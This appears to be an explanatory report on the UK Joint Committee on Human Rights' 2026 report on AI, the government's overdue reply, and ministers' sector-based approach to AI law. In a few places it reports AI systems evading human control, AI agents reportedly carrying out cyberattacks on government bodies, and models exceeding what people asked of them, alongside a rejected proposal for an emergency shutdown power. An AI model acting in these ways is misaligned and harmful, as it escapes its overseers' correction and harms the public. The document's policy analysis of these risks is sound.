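# The UK government's response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights report on AI

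## The committee's report and its 20 recommendations

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the UK government for a dedicated law on artificial intelligence (AI), including bans on some uses, legal duties on the organisations that build AI systems, and a new regulator. Ministers had until 14 November to reply but had made no commitments by late November, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

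### The committee and its inquiry

The committee has up to six members from the elected House of Commons and up to six from the unelected House of Lords. It examines human rights in the UK but does not take up individual cases. It also routinely checks remedial orders, which ministers use to amend laws that the courts have found incompatible with human rights. The committee can demand documents, question witnesses and appoint specialist advisers, but it cannot make law, and ministers can reject its recommendations.

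The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party). Half the committee therefore belongs to Labour, the governing party, whose policy the report criticises.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, chairs the committee, but the crossbencher Lord Alton of Liverpool chaired much of its work on the report. *Uncorrected oral evidence* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025), the transcript of a hearing on 29 October 2025, lists Lord Alton as chair and Sobel as a member. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade news site PPC Land, reports that Lord Alton also chaired the meeting of 9 September 2026 at which the committee agreed the final text, with ten members present.

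According to UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee set out to examine what regulation might be needed to safeguard human rights when people develop and use AI, and what that could mean for future laws. The committee opened the inquiry on 25 July 2025 and invited written submissions until 5 September. It received more than 70, then held ten oral evidence sessions. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, was the inquiry's specialist adviser.

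The Joint Committee on Human Rights held an early session on the concepts behind AI and their implications for human rights, which it said would inform any legislation the government might bring forward. In October it heard from two researchers and a broadcaster. In January 2026 it heard from people in the industry, including the chief executive of Locai Labs, a research director at LawZero, and Google's global head of human rights. On 4 February members questioned three regulators whose fields AI affects: Ofcom, which oversees online safety; the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Meta and Microsoft gave evidence on 25 February, followed immediately by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan.

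Most of these witnesses had a stake in the answer. Campaign groups wanted regulation, companies would have to comply with it, and the regulators' own powers were under discussion. Privacy International, which campaigns against intrusive uses of data, gave written and oral evidence. It recommended, among other things, treating AI like any other technology and expecting it to comply with human rights law. Narayan similarly told the committee, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament, that liability under existing legislation is the same whether a system uses AI or an older statistical method. The minister saw this as a reason to build up the capacity to apply existing laws, while Privacy International said the government was failing to enforce this standard and complains of nearly a decade of missed opportunities to regulate.

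Several months passed between the last hearing and the report, and Andy Burnham became Prime Minister as the inquiry was drawing to a close. On 20 July 2026 Narayan, until then a junior minister in the science department, became Minister of State for AI with a right to attend Cabinet, working across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Joint Committee on Human Rights welcomed the promotion. Members argued that the evidence they had taken remained useful because the same person still held the brief. They also conceded that much had happened in AI since they stopped taking evidence, and said they might return to the subject.

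### What the report covers

The report has 233 paragraphs in five chapters, which cover in turn what AI is, which human rights issues it raises, what law and policy already apply, where those protections fail, and what should replace or supplement them. The fourth chapter, on the failings, is the longest at about 20 pages. It covers the stages of an AI system's life in order, from design and testing, through use, to what happens after something goes wrong.

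The committee takes its definition of AI from the House of Commons Library, which describes it as shorthand for technologies that perform functions normally associated with human thinking, such as reasoning, learning and solving problems. Much AI depends on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in existing data and builds a statistical model from them. The model can then make predictions or produce other outputs from new data.

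The committee divides AI systems broadly into task-specific systems, which do one job such as filtering spam, and generative systems, which use a foundation model. A developer trains a foundation model on a very large amount of data so that it can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The report also covers AI agents, which are programs that make decisions and act towards a set objective, alone or with other agents.

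This broad definition affects all of the committee's recommendations. A law that used it would cover a spam filter, a council's fraud detection software and the most capable general-purpose models. It would also cover supply chains in which one company trains a model, a second adapts it, a third sells the product and an employer or police force uses it. Several other parliamentary committees had looked at parts of this field, including weapons and justice. The members thought their committee was well suited to the subject because AI affects many departments and their remit covers them all.

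### The case for acting

The committee accepts that AI can bring economic growth and help to protect human rights. It also credits the government with taking important steps on some risks, especially in national security. But it criticises ministers for concentrating on growth while the technology has created risks that the law was not designed to handle.

One of these risks is that people often cannot tell why an AI system produced a particular result, which is what the committee means by a "black box". Often they do not even know that an organisation used AI on them. The problem is made worse because a single system may process huge numbers of cases quickly, so a fault can harm many people before anyone notices.

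Witnesses told the committee about software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker flagged this way may see only a letter from a manager. If she learns that software was involved, the manager may be unable to explain why it flagged her. The company that wrote the software could explain more, but she has no dealings with it. Other employers may be using the same software and getting the same mistakes. A bad manager could treat her just as unfairly, but she would know whom to accuse, and the unfairness would be limited to one workplace.

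The committee rests its case mainly on three rights. The first is equality and non-discrimination, which is at stake when, as the committee also heard, prison authorities use AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The second is privacy and data protection, which is at stake when cameras scan and recognise faces in public without consent. The third is the right to an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to have a breach of one's rights corrected. This right is in some ways the most exposed, because a person must know about a breach and be able to show what caused it before any court or regulator can help. The committee also heard about sexualised deepfakes (AI-generated fake images) of women and girls.

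These examples show that the harms are real and varied, but not how common they are, and the report's summary gives no figures for that. The committee's case does not depend on a high rate, because the committee was asking whether existing law could prevent harm and compensate people for it. A handful of well-documented failures with no clear route to redress would be evidence that the law could not.

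The committee says that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems on or for people. Deployers are often smaller and poorer, and they know less about how a system works. Data protection law shows how this happens. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* points out that under the GDPR, the data protection regulation that the UK kept after leaving the European Union, the organisation that decides how to use personal data must explain an automated decision, even if it bought the system from someone else. The committee wants those best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

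This principle is hard to dispute, but it does not always make the developer responsible. A software company can test whether its product treats ethnic groups differently, which the employer who buys it usually cannot do. With face recognition, the police may have more control than the developer, because they decide where to put the cameras, whose faces to search for and what to do about a match. The committee would place duties on everyone in the chain and vary them according to each party's role. That is fairer than putting every duty on one party, but it makes the law more complicated, because somebody has to decide where one company's role ends and the next one's begins.

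Members also insist that none of this need hold back the use of AI for economic growth "where it can be done safely". The committee would give up growth that could not be achieved safely, and would expect the government to do the same.

### Conclusions and recommendations

The report ends with 59 numbered findings, which Rijo counts as 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations. The conclusions are what the committee thinks is true, such as that the law on AI is fragmented, and the recommendations are what it wants the government to do about it. Ministers have to deal mainly with the recommendations, and they can agree with a conclusion while rejecting the remedy attached to it. For example, they could accept that regulation is fragmented but promise better coordination between existing regulators instead of creating a new one.

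The table below lists the committee's main proposals by subject. Its rows do not match the 20 numbered recommendations one for one. The proposals are drawn from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), and from the passages of the report that Rijo quotes.

| Subject | What the committee proposes |
|---|---|
| **New law** | Introduce a dedicated AI Bill covering the whole supply chain and every stage of a system's life |
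| | Use the Bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights |
| | Put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes of practice |
| | Keep a leading role in international AI summits and seek to join agreements on AI safety |
| **Risk tiers and bans** | Classify AI systems and models by risk, with heavier obligations for higher risks |
| | Ask less of low-risk uses, such as shopping, planning social events and simple administration |
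| | Ban uses incompatible with human rights, such as subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data |
| | Ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control |
| | Consult the public on the exact list of bans |
| **Prior approval and due diligence** | Require permission before anyone supplies or uses a system with a high risk of harming human rights |
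| | Make everyone in the supply chain look for and prevent unacceptable risks, according to their role and the gravity of the risk |
| **Transparency and automated decisions** | Set mandatory transparency requirements at every stage of a system's life |
| | Make organisations disclose and explain their use of AI where it significantly affects people |
| | Clarify and strengthen the data protection rules on automated decisions |
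| | Stop counting the mere presence of a person in the process as meaningful human involvement |
| **Regulator and sanctions** | Create a single, independent AI regulator by Act of Parliament |
| | Give it power to issue codes of practice, take systems off the market and punish wrongdoing |
| **Redress** | Make the regulator the central point of contact for concerns about AI |
| | Ensure that people have a way to seek redress when AI harms them |

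The proposals depend on one another. If the new law classed the workplace software described earlier as high-risk, its developer would have to look for foreseeable harm while designing it and get approval before selling it. The employer would have its own duties, and would have to tell staff that it was using the software and what for. A manager who signed off whatever the software produced would not count as a human safeguard. A worker who thought the result unfair could complain to a single regulator, which could act against the developer as well as the employer.

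The recommendations would work less well if ministers adopted only some of them. Without a regulator, a worker told that AI was involved would be no better off. The regulator would in turn depend on disclosure, because otherwise it would hear only from people who had found out some other way. Approval and the heavier duties would apply only to systems in the upper risk tiers, so a narrow definition of "high-risk" would exempt most systems from them.

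Redress is the least developed part of the proposals. The committee made the right to an effective remedy one of its three main concerns but did not give redress a separate heading in the chapter of proposals. The press notice covers it mainly through disclosure and the regulator's role as a point of contact. Sobel said that people should have avenues of redress if something goes wrong, but did not specify in the notice what form these should take, such as a right to compensation, a tribunal or an ombudsman.

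The committee's notice mentions subliminal techniques, profiling and biometric data as possible subjects for a ban, but omits the inference of emotions. It also omits the report's most far-reaching proposal, a ban on developing very powerful systems that could cause widespread harm or escape human control. The report gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples, terms usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks and AI that far exceeds them. The ban would stop some companies from building systems they have said they intend to build. Anyone who read only the committee's publicity would think the report was just a plan to regulate how organisations use AI.

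The committee's request for a new law goes further than anything ministers had promised. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, they said they would seek legislation placing requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", which would have applied to a few companies. The committee wants a law that covers AI in general, is graded by risk, and implements the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UK has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

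### The European comparison

The committee suggests that the European Union's AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for the scope of the due diligence duties, with provisions adapted to the UK. The Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, largely through what Cutter describes as a product-safety approach. Most of its obligations therefore fall on the provider that puts a system on the market.

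The committee would like developers of risky AI to make sure their systems are safe before release, as product-safety law already expects of a kettle manufacturer. Its proposed scheme resembles the European one, with tiers of risk and bans at the top.

The committee does not go as far as recommending that Britain copy the EU's Act. Sobel, its chair, said on the day of publication that no country has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose", which includes the EU's law. The committee can therefore use the Act as a starting point but cannot cite it as a working model, and ministers who doubt that a general AI law can work could quote Sobel.

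## The overdue government reply

At the start of December 2026, the government had still not replied to the committee, more than two weeks after the 14 November deadline. The latest evidence is *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which ten organisations sent to the Prime Minister on 17 November to complain that ministers had not responded. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, posted the letter on 1 December alongside a petition, without changing the complaint.

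Ministers do not seem to have asked for more time either. The most recent published letter to the committee from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, appears to be the one Parliament lists as *Correspondence from Kanishka Naranyan MP* (2026), dated 1 April, more than five months before the report came out. Parliament took 15 days to publish that letter, so a request sent before the deadline would probably be public by now, though one sent in late November might not be.

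On 30 November, Andy Burnham sent a two-page letter about AI to the Liaison Committee, not the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, Burnham, 2026). The Liaison Committee is where the chairs of select committees question the Prime Minister.

### The two-month convention

The Joint Committee on Human Rights stated at the top of its report that the government had two months to respond, the usual period for select committees. Cabinet Office guidance for civil servants, known as the Osmotherly Rules, asks departments to aim to reply within that time, and the legal news site Local Government Lawyer calls the period a convention. No law sets the deadline, and ministers face no penalty for missing it.

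Ministers normally reply to each recommendation by accepting, partly accepting, rejecting or noting it. Noting a recommendation means acknowledging it without promising anything. The committee can then publish the reply as a special report, as it did in November 2025 with the reply on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025).

Even a favourable reply may not lead to legislation. In January 2025 the government answered a report on AI governance from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Nearly two years later they had not introduced a bill to do this.

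Ministers can also answer without deciding anything. In July 2025 the human rights committee published a report on forced labour in supply chains, asking for mandatory human rights due diligence, a ban on importing goods made with forced labour and stricter enforcement of the Modern Slavery Act. *Government respond to Forced Labour inquiry*, by the retail trade body BRC, reports that the government acknowledged these proposals and largely pointed to a review of business conduct already under way. The AI report also asks for due diligence duties, and ministers could respond to that request in the same way.

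### How long earlier replies took

Ministers were late with at least two other replies to this committee in 2025. One concerned the Crime and Policing Bill, and UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* gives the dates of the report and the reply. The other concerned transnational repression (foreign states' attempts to threaten or silence people living in the UK), and a Home Office minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026) gives its dates.

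| Subject of the report | Report published | Government reply | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and Policing Bill | 14 July 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 119 |
| Transnational repression | 30 July 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 92 |
| Human rights and AI | 14 September 2026 | None by 1 December 2026 | 78 so far |

Two months from 14 September is 61 days, so the AI reply was late by any count, but the committee had waited longer for the replies on transnational repression and the Crime and Policing Bill. The wait would match the first of these if ministers replied on 15 December, and the second if they replied on 11 January 2027. This comparison makes the AI delay look slightly better than it is, because both of the 2025 waits included Parliament's long summer break and this one did not.

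The Crime and Policing Bill is the more awkward precedent for the government. Ministers had written the bill and were taking it through Parliament at the time, so they presumably already had a position on it, but they still took almost twice as long to reply as the convention allows.

The most recent comparable document on AI is the UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026), published on 15 May. It went to the Communications and Digital Committee, whose chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed it. According to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), she was pleased that ministers had confirmed they no longer preferred an opt-out system, in which developers could train AI on copyright works unless the owners objected. Ministers had already set out this position, the main one in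 the reply, in March, about two months earlier.

### What the committee can do

A committee can chase a late reply but cannot force ministers to produce one. It can write to them, call them to give evidence or publish a report about the delay. Individual members can also submit written questions, which a department must respond to on the record. The Home Office described its progress on transnational repression in response to such a question in May 2026.

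These methods have often failed when a department is determined to be slow, or is merely disorganised. Local Government Lawyer reported that the housing department answered none of seven committee reports from the 2022–23 session within two months. The committee that scrutinises the department published a report on the problem. Its chair, Clive Betts, said members had spent extra time and money chasing the department, "frequently to no avail".

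The human rights committee does press ministers once it has a reply to dispute. It published the government's reply on the Crime and Policing Bill and responded within three days with its *Letter to the Minister of State for Policing and Crime prevention* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025). The policing minister wrote to the committee about the bill in January, and in February the committee wrote again about a proposed offence of concealing one's identity at protests. The lack of a reply on AI therefore also delays the committee's follow-up, because members cannot challenge the government's reasoning until ministers say which recommendations they reject and why.

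Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, was present when Burnham made his first appearance as Prime Minister before the Liaison Committee on 30 November, according to that committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026).

### The joint letter

The letter of 17 November went to Burnham, with a copy to Narayan. Its signatories came from Glitch, 5Rights Foundation, Action for Race Equality, Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, Open Rights Group, Privacy International, Public Law Project and the Trade Justice Movement. Most of these are campaigning or legal organisations that already wanted AI regulation. The letter is good evidence of the missed deadline and of what these groups want, but it provides little evidence of wider opinion.

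They asked for an AI Bill that would, at a minimum:

- place mandatory obligations on everyone involved in an AI system, from development to use;
- prohibit AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
- guarantee an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold organisations to account;
- ratify the Framework Convention;
- contain no exceptions or exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

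Most of this follows the committee's own plan, with less detail. The signatories left out risk tiers and prior approval for high-risk systems, and did not specifically ask for the committee's ban on very powerful systems that could escape human control. Their demand for no exemptions seems to go further than the committee's main proposals, but they did not say which exemptions they had in mind. National security is an obvious candidate, and would be a difficult one, because the Framework Convention lets governments leave out national security activities.

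The signatories were also concerned that the government's silence might reflect an approach which "systematically overlooks the human rights implications of AI technologies". They said it gave them little confidence in the government's commitment to dealing with the risks, and reminded Burnham that he had promised in his Labour conference speech to be "clear-eyed" about them.

### Why ministers have not replied

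The delay alone is weak evidence of neglect. Ministers took longer over both of the 2025 replies, and reports on subjects other than human rights also get late replies. Under the previous government, the housing department took more than two months to answer a report about rented homes, probably just because it was slow.

The signatories could have made a stronger case from the government's wider record. In February 2026 the human rights committee complained to a minister, in *Annual Human Rights and Democracy Report* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), that the government had not published this yearly report since taking office. The gap had reached nearly three years. The committee argued that publishing such reports shows a government is serious about human rights. The gap suggests that human rights were a low priority, although the Foreign Office is responsible for the report and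 the committee complained before Burnham became Prime Minister.

Burnham's arrival is another possible explanation, but the ban on new policy commitments during the handover cannot explain this delay, because he had been in office for about eight weeks when the AI report came out. His arrival did delay at least one other reply. On 10 July 2026 the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, told a Commons committee that he could not answer its report on leasehold reform by 27 July. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Housing and Planning* (2026), Pennycook blamed the previous Prime Minister's resignation and the ban.

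*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) noted that Burnham's declared priorities were the cost of living, regional devolution and social care, whereas Keir Starmer had often presented AI as a source of growth. These priorities may well have made the new government slower to form a view on AI law, but nothing published connects them to the missing reply.

The reorganisation of departments is a better explanation for the delay. On 22 July the government announced that it would break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AI policy. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity moved to the housing ministry. AI growth and investment went to the business department. Koopman (2026) reported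 in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the culture department was to take over responsibility for the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The committee's recommendations concern all of these subjects, so a full reply would probably need agreement from at least four departments.

The move was also unfinished when the report was published. Six days earlier, on 8 September, three ministers had written to Parliament about the changes, in a letter that appears in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes*. Koopman reported that the ministers admitted a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department and some staff did not know where they would work.

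Other committees ran into the same confusion. In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and digital policy, had to ask which minister was in charge of AI and copyright. In September the science minister, McDonald (2026), answered one part of a letter from another committee chair and left the questions about AI safety to Narayan.

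All this is good evidence that the reorganisation made it harder to answer Parliament about AI, though no minister has publicly blamed it for this delay. The reorganisation does not fully excuse the delay, because Narayan could reply quickly when a letter was simple. Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, wrote on 16 September to ask about the government's approach to AI regulation, and Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September.

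That answer was short and committed the government to nothing. Narayan said ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Writing that to one chair is much easier than responding to 20 recommendations, several of which call for a yes or a no. A government that has not decided whether it wants an AI Bill has good reason to delay a reply that would require a decision.

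By late November there was plenty of evidence that ministers had not settled their AI policy. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the day should be seen as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the exchange published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He had also just created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Unsettled policy is the explanation for the delay with the most evidence, and the reorganisation probably made the delay worse.

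This does not entirely clear the government of the signatories' charge, which the content of that day's announcement supports better than the missed deadline does. Burnham set out four principles for international agreement: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that does good and stays out of the wrong hands. None of them mentions discrimination, privacy or redress, the three concerns at the centre of the committee's report. Ministers were paying attention to AI, but mainly to the most advanced systems and the danger of losing control of them.

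It is also hard to see why ministers could not have sent a holding letter. Pennycook sent one 17 days before a deadline, during a change of Prime Minister, giving the reason for the delay and a rough date for a proper answer. A similar letter to the human rights committee would not have required ministers to settle their AI policy.

Ministers now have a second report to answer. On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which covers AI safety and security, including liability, redress and digital rights. Under the same convention, that reply is due by 18 January 2027. Ministers might prefer to settle their position once and answer both committees together, though this is only a guess. If they did so on that date, the human rights committee would have waited 126 days.

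## The government's approach to AI legislation

Ministers have not yet replied to the committee, so the best guide to their position is their other statements and the laws they have passed or proposed. They argue that AI has so many uses that one general law would suit few of them. They think existing regulators should deal with AI, and Parliament should add narrow laws when a particular harm appears. Ministers once planned to make an exception to this approach for the companies that build the most powerful models, but they have gradually backed away from that plan since 2024.

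### The sector-based approach and the 2024 promise

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out the sector-based approach in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, within their own fields, but chose not to write those principles into law. A good argument for dividing the work this way is that these regulators already have powers and understand their fields. A program that misreads a hospital scan may use much the same technique as one that wrongly rejects a job applicant, but someone who understands hospitals is better placed to catch the first mistake, and someone who understands hiring the second.

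The argument works less well for general-purpose models, because a single model can be used in every field at once and no sector regulator is responsible for the company that trained it. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised an exception, with binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

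Ministers had already weakened the promise about powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024. They said only that they would "seek" to legislate, and they did not list an AI bill for the session.

In January 2025, ministers repeated their 2024 promise to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by early 2026 they were promising something different. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, recalled at a human rights committee hearing in February that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had promised appropriate legislation to fill any gaps in AI regulation. This sounds broader than the 2024 plan but commits ministers to less, because someone must first look for the gaps. The earlier plan only required ministers to decide which developers to regulate and what to require of them. The new session of Parliament that opened in 2026 had produced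 no AI bill by December.

### Narayan's defence of the approach

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the transcript of the 25 February hearing, Narayan defended the approach at length. He told members that the government regulates better when it can talk about specific risks. He described the UK's system as "primarily sector-led rather than sweeping across the economy horizontally", and said that static rules might not suit how AI was likely to develop.

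Ministers could cite the EU in support of this. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through the legislative process. The human rights committee's plan to leave the details to codes of practice would avoid some of this problem, because codes are quicker to change.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could stop an organisation from deploying a risky AI system. Narayan could name only the conditions that data protection law sets for automated decisions. He said that in most other areas, regulators check compliance after release. Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need approval before release, and Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet. He added that the AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models before release, and called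 the combination "an appropriate starting position".

His comparison is more reasonable than it may sound. A regulator can check whether a medicine is safe for its stated use, but a general-purpose model has no stated use, and nobody could approve in advance everything people will do with it. However, a program that ranks job applicants or flags suspicious benefit claims has a use as definite as a medicine's, and programs like these cause many of the harms in the committee's report.

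Narayan's best evidence was a gap in the Online Safety Act that ministers had already found. The Act covers services where users interact with one another, search services and pornography sites, so a chatbot that was none of these might not be covered. Ministers therefore asked Parliament, through the Crime and Policing Bill, for powers to bring such chatbots within the Act. The approach worked here as ministers intend. They saw a specific danger and used a bill already going through Parliament, which was much quicker than starting a general law.

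Onwurah wanted more than one example. She asked whether anyone had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that the previous science committee had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" of that kind. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own fields, and he agreed that his confidence about gaps did not extend to other sectors.

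The main weakness in the government's case is that ministers who wait for harms to come to their attention will mostly find the ones people can see. Bereaved parents met Narayan and Kendall to describe what their children had experienced online, and Narayan said their testimony was one reason ministers had reviewed the gaps in online safety law. But a worker whose employer's software has marked her as a problem cannot lobby a minister about it if she does not know the software exists.

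Lord Murray of Blidworth gave an example from inside government. In 2024 it emerged that a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm for spotting possible benefit fraud was producing discriminatory results. He said the government became aware of this because campaign groups had challenged it. Narayan answered that departments must enforce the standards and contracts they already have.

He left several questions to answer by letter, including whether other regulators had looked for gaps and what powers the Government Digital Service has to enforce standards across departments. Lord Alton asked him to reply within about a week because the committee needed the answers for its draft report. The letter that Parliament lists under Naranyan is dated 1 April, five weeks after the hearing.

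Narayan also welcomed a change in the international debate. He had just returned from an AI summit in New Delhi, where he said people had talked about current harms, such as threats to child safety and violence against women and girls. He called the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park "a very insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks. Unfair treatment by an employer or a council is also a current harm, so the committee could reasonably have hoped it would get more attention. Within months, however, the government was talking mainly about AI systems that act on their own.

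### The first months of Burnham's government

Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes two developments that had increased the pressure on ministers to legislate for frontier models by early October. AI agents from American companies had reportedly carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the US. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned and warned that AI companies were not acting responsibly.

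Besides Narayan's promotion, a new AI Taskforce now reported directly to the Prime Minister. Its chair was Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. These changes brought AI policy closer to Burnham but gave no one new legal powers over AI companies.

Ministers also rejected a proposal to legislate for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Kelly (2026) reported on 7 September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that peers wanted these powers. The Cabinet Office opposed the idea within days. Its spokesperson told BBC News that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that people could still develop or misuse a blocked model elsewhere (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, Slashdot, 2026). That is true, but it is a better reason not to rely on such a switch than not to have one, since blocking a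 faulty model could still limit the damage inside the British organisations that use it.

In a short reply to Liam Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. Byrne had presumably asked about a rumoured letter. To set out the government's approach, Narayan enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*, and he described the safety and security of the British people as the government's overriding priority. He did not mention the human rights committee's report, which had been published nine days earlier.

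At the Labour Party conference a few days later, Narayan called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and said countries had to build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He was most concerned about present risks, and named cyberattacks, AI tools that could increase biochemical dangers, and models that go beyond what people asked them to do. He took the warnings from people inside AI companies seriously but thought human extinction was many difficult steps away.

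According to Breese, Narayan also said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

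Even if Narayan were right about copyright, copyright law would not be much of a substitute for a bill. British organisations mostly use frontier models that American companies have trained abroad, which a restriction on training in Britain would not affect. The restriction would also be a poor way to ban a dangerous technology, since any developer with enough licensed material could still lawfully train a model.

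### The measures of 12 October

The government's most detailed statement on AI was *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech given at Imperial College London four weeks after the committee's report. Narayan began with the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as new laws.

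This is a serious argument, and probably the ministers' best. A regulator that does not understand the systems it regulates will miss dangers or forbid harmless things, and Britain has spent three years building up a body of experts who do understand them. But an Act of Parliament gave the factory inspectors their powers to enter mills and enforce the rules, and the AI Security Institute has no equivalent. Narayan's example therefore supports the committee's request for a statutory regulator at least as well as it supports the government's approach.

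He promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A written statement to Parliament on the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), set out what the government would do in the meantime.

The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had spent several weeks talking to AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Such testing can find dangers that a company has missed or would prefer not to publicise. However, it has no legal force, so a developer can decline to hand over a model, or release one after the institute finds a problem with it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the UK's arrangements.

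In February, Narayan told the human rights committee that the institute's access was unparalleled and that he saw no reason to put it on a statutory footing. The October statement makes that answer less convincing, because if ministers had to negotiate for weeks to keep existing access, it was less secure than he suggested.

The second measure was cyber hardening, which means finding and repairing weaknesses before attackers can use them. Experts in the Government Cyber Unit had used frontier AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. The extension needed no new law because the government was working on its own systems.

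This is the most concrete item in the statement, although he did not say how many of the 1,352 weaknesses were serious. It also has some value for human rights, since departments hold a lot of personal information that an attacker could steal. It would not show whether a department's own AI treats people fairly, because a secure program can still discriminate.

The government was also starting to plan for serious incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Officials would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the incident and help those affected. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the culture department were working on the plans, which Narayan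 called "first steps". The plans did not require AI companies to report incidents.

Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reported that the minister thought this urgent because, he said, it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent breach of Australian health care systems. Because a new law could take a year or more to pass, he had good reason to begin with measures that need no legislation.

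Narayan also warned AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The committee wants Parliament to make much the same principle a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Narayan offered it only as advice, and he did not say what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Another proposal was about verification, which means independently checking a company's claims about how it developed and tested a system. Narayan said the government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help. The Cabinet Office promised more details in the coming months.

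### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, was the only part of the October package that could lead directly to new legal duties. It is meant to protect essential services such as health care, energy and drinking water. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported in August that ministers had suggested additions to the bill, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers.

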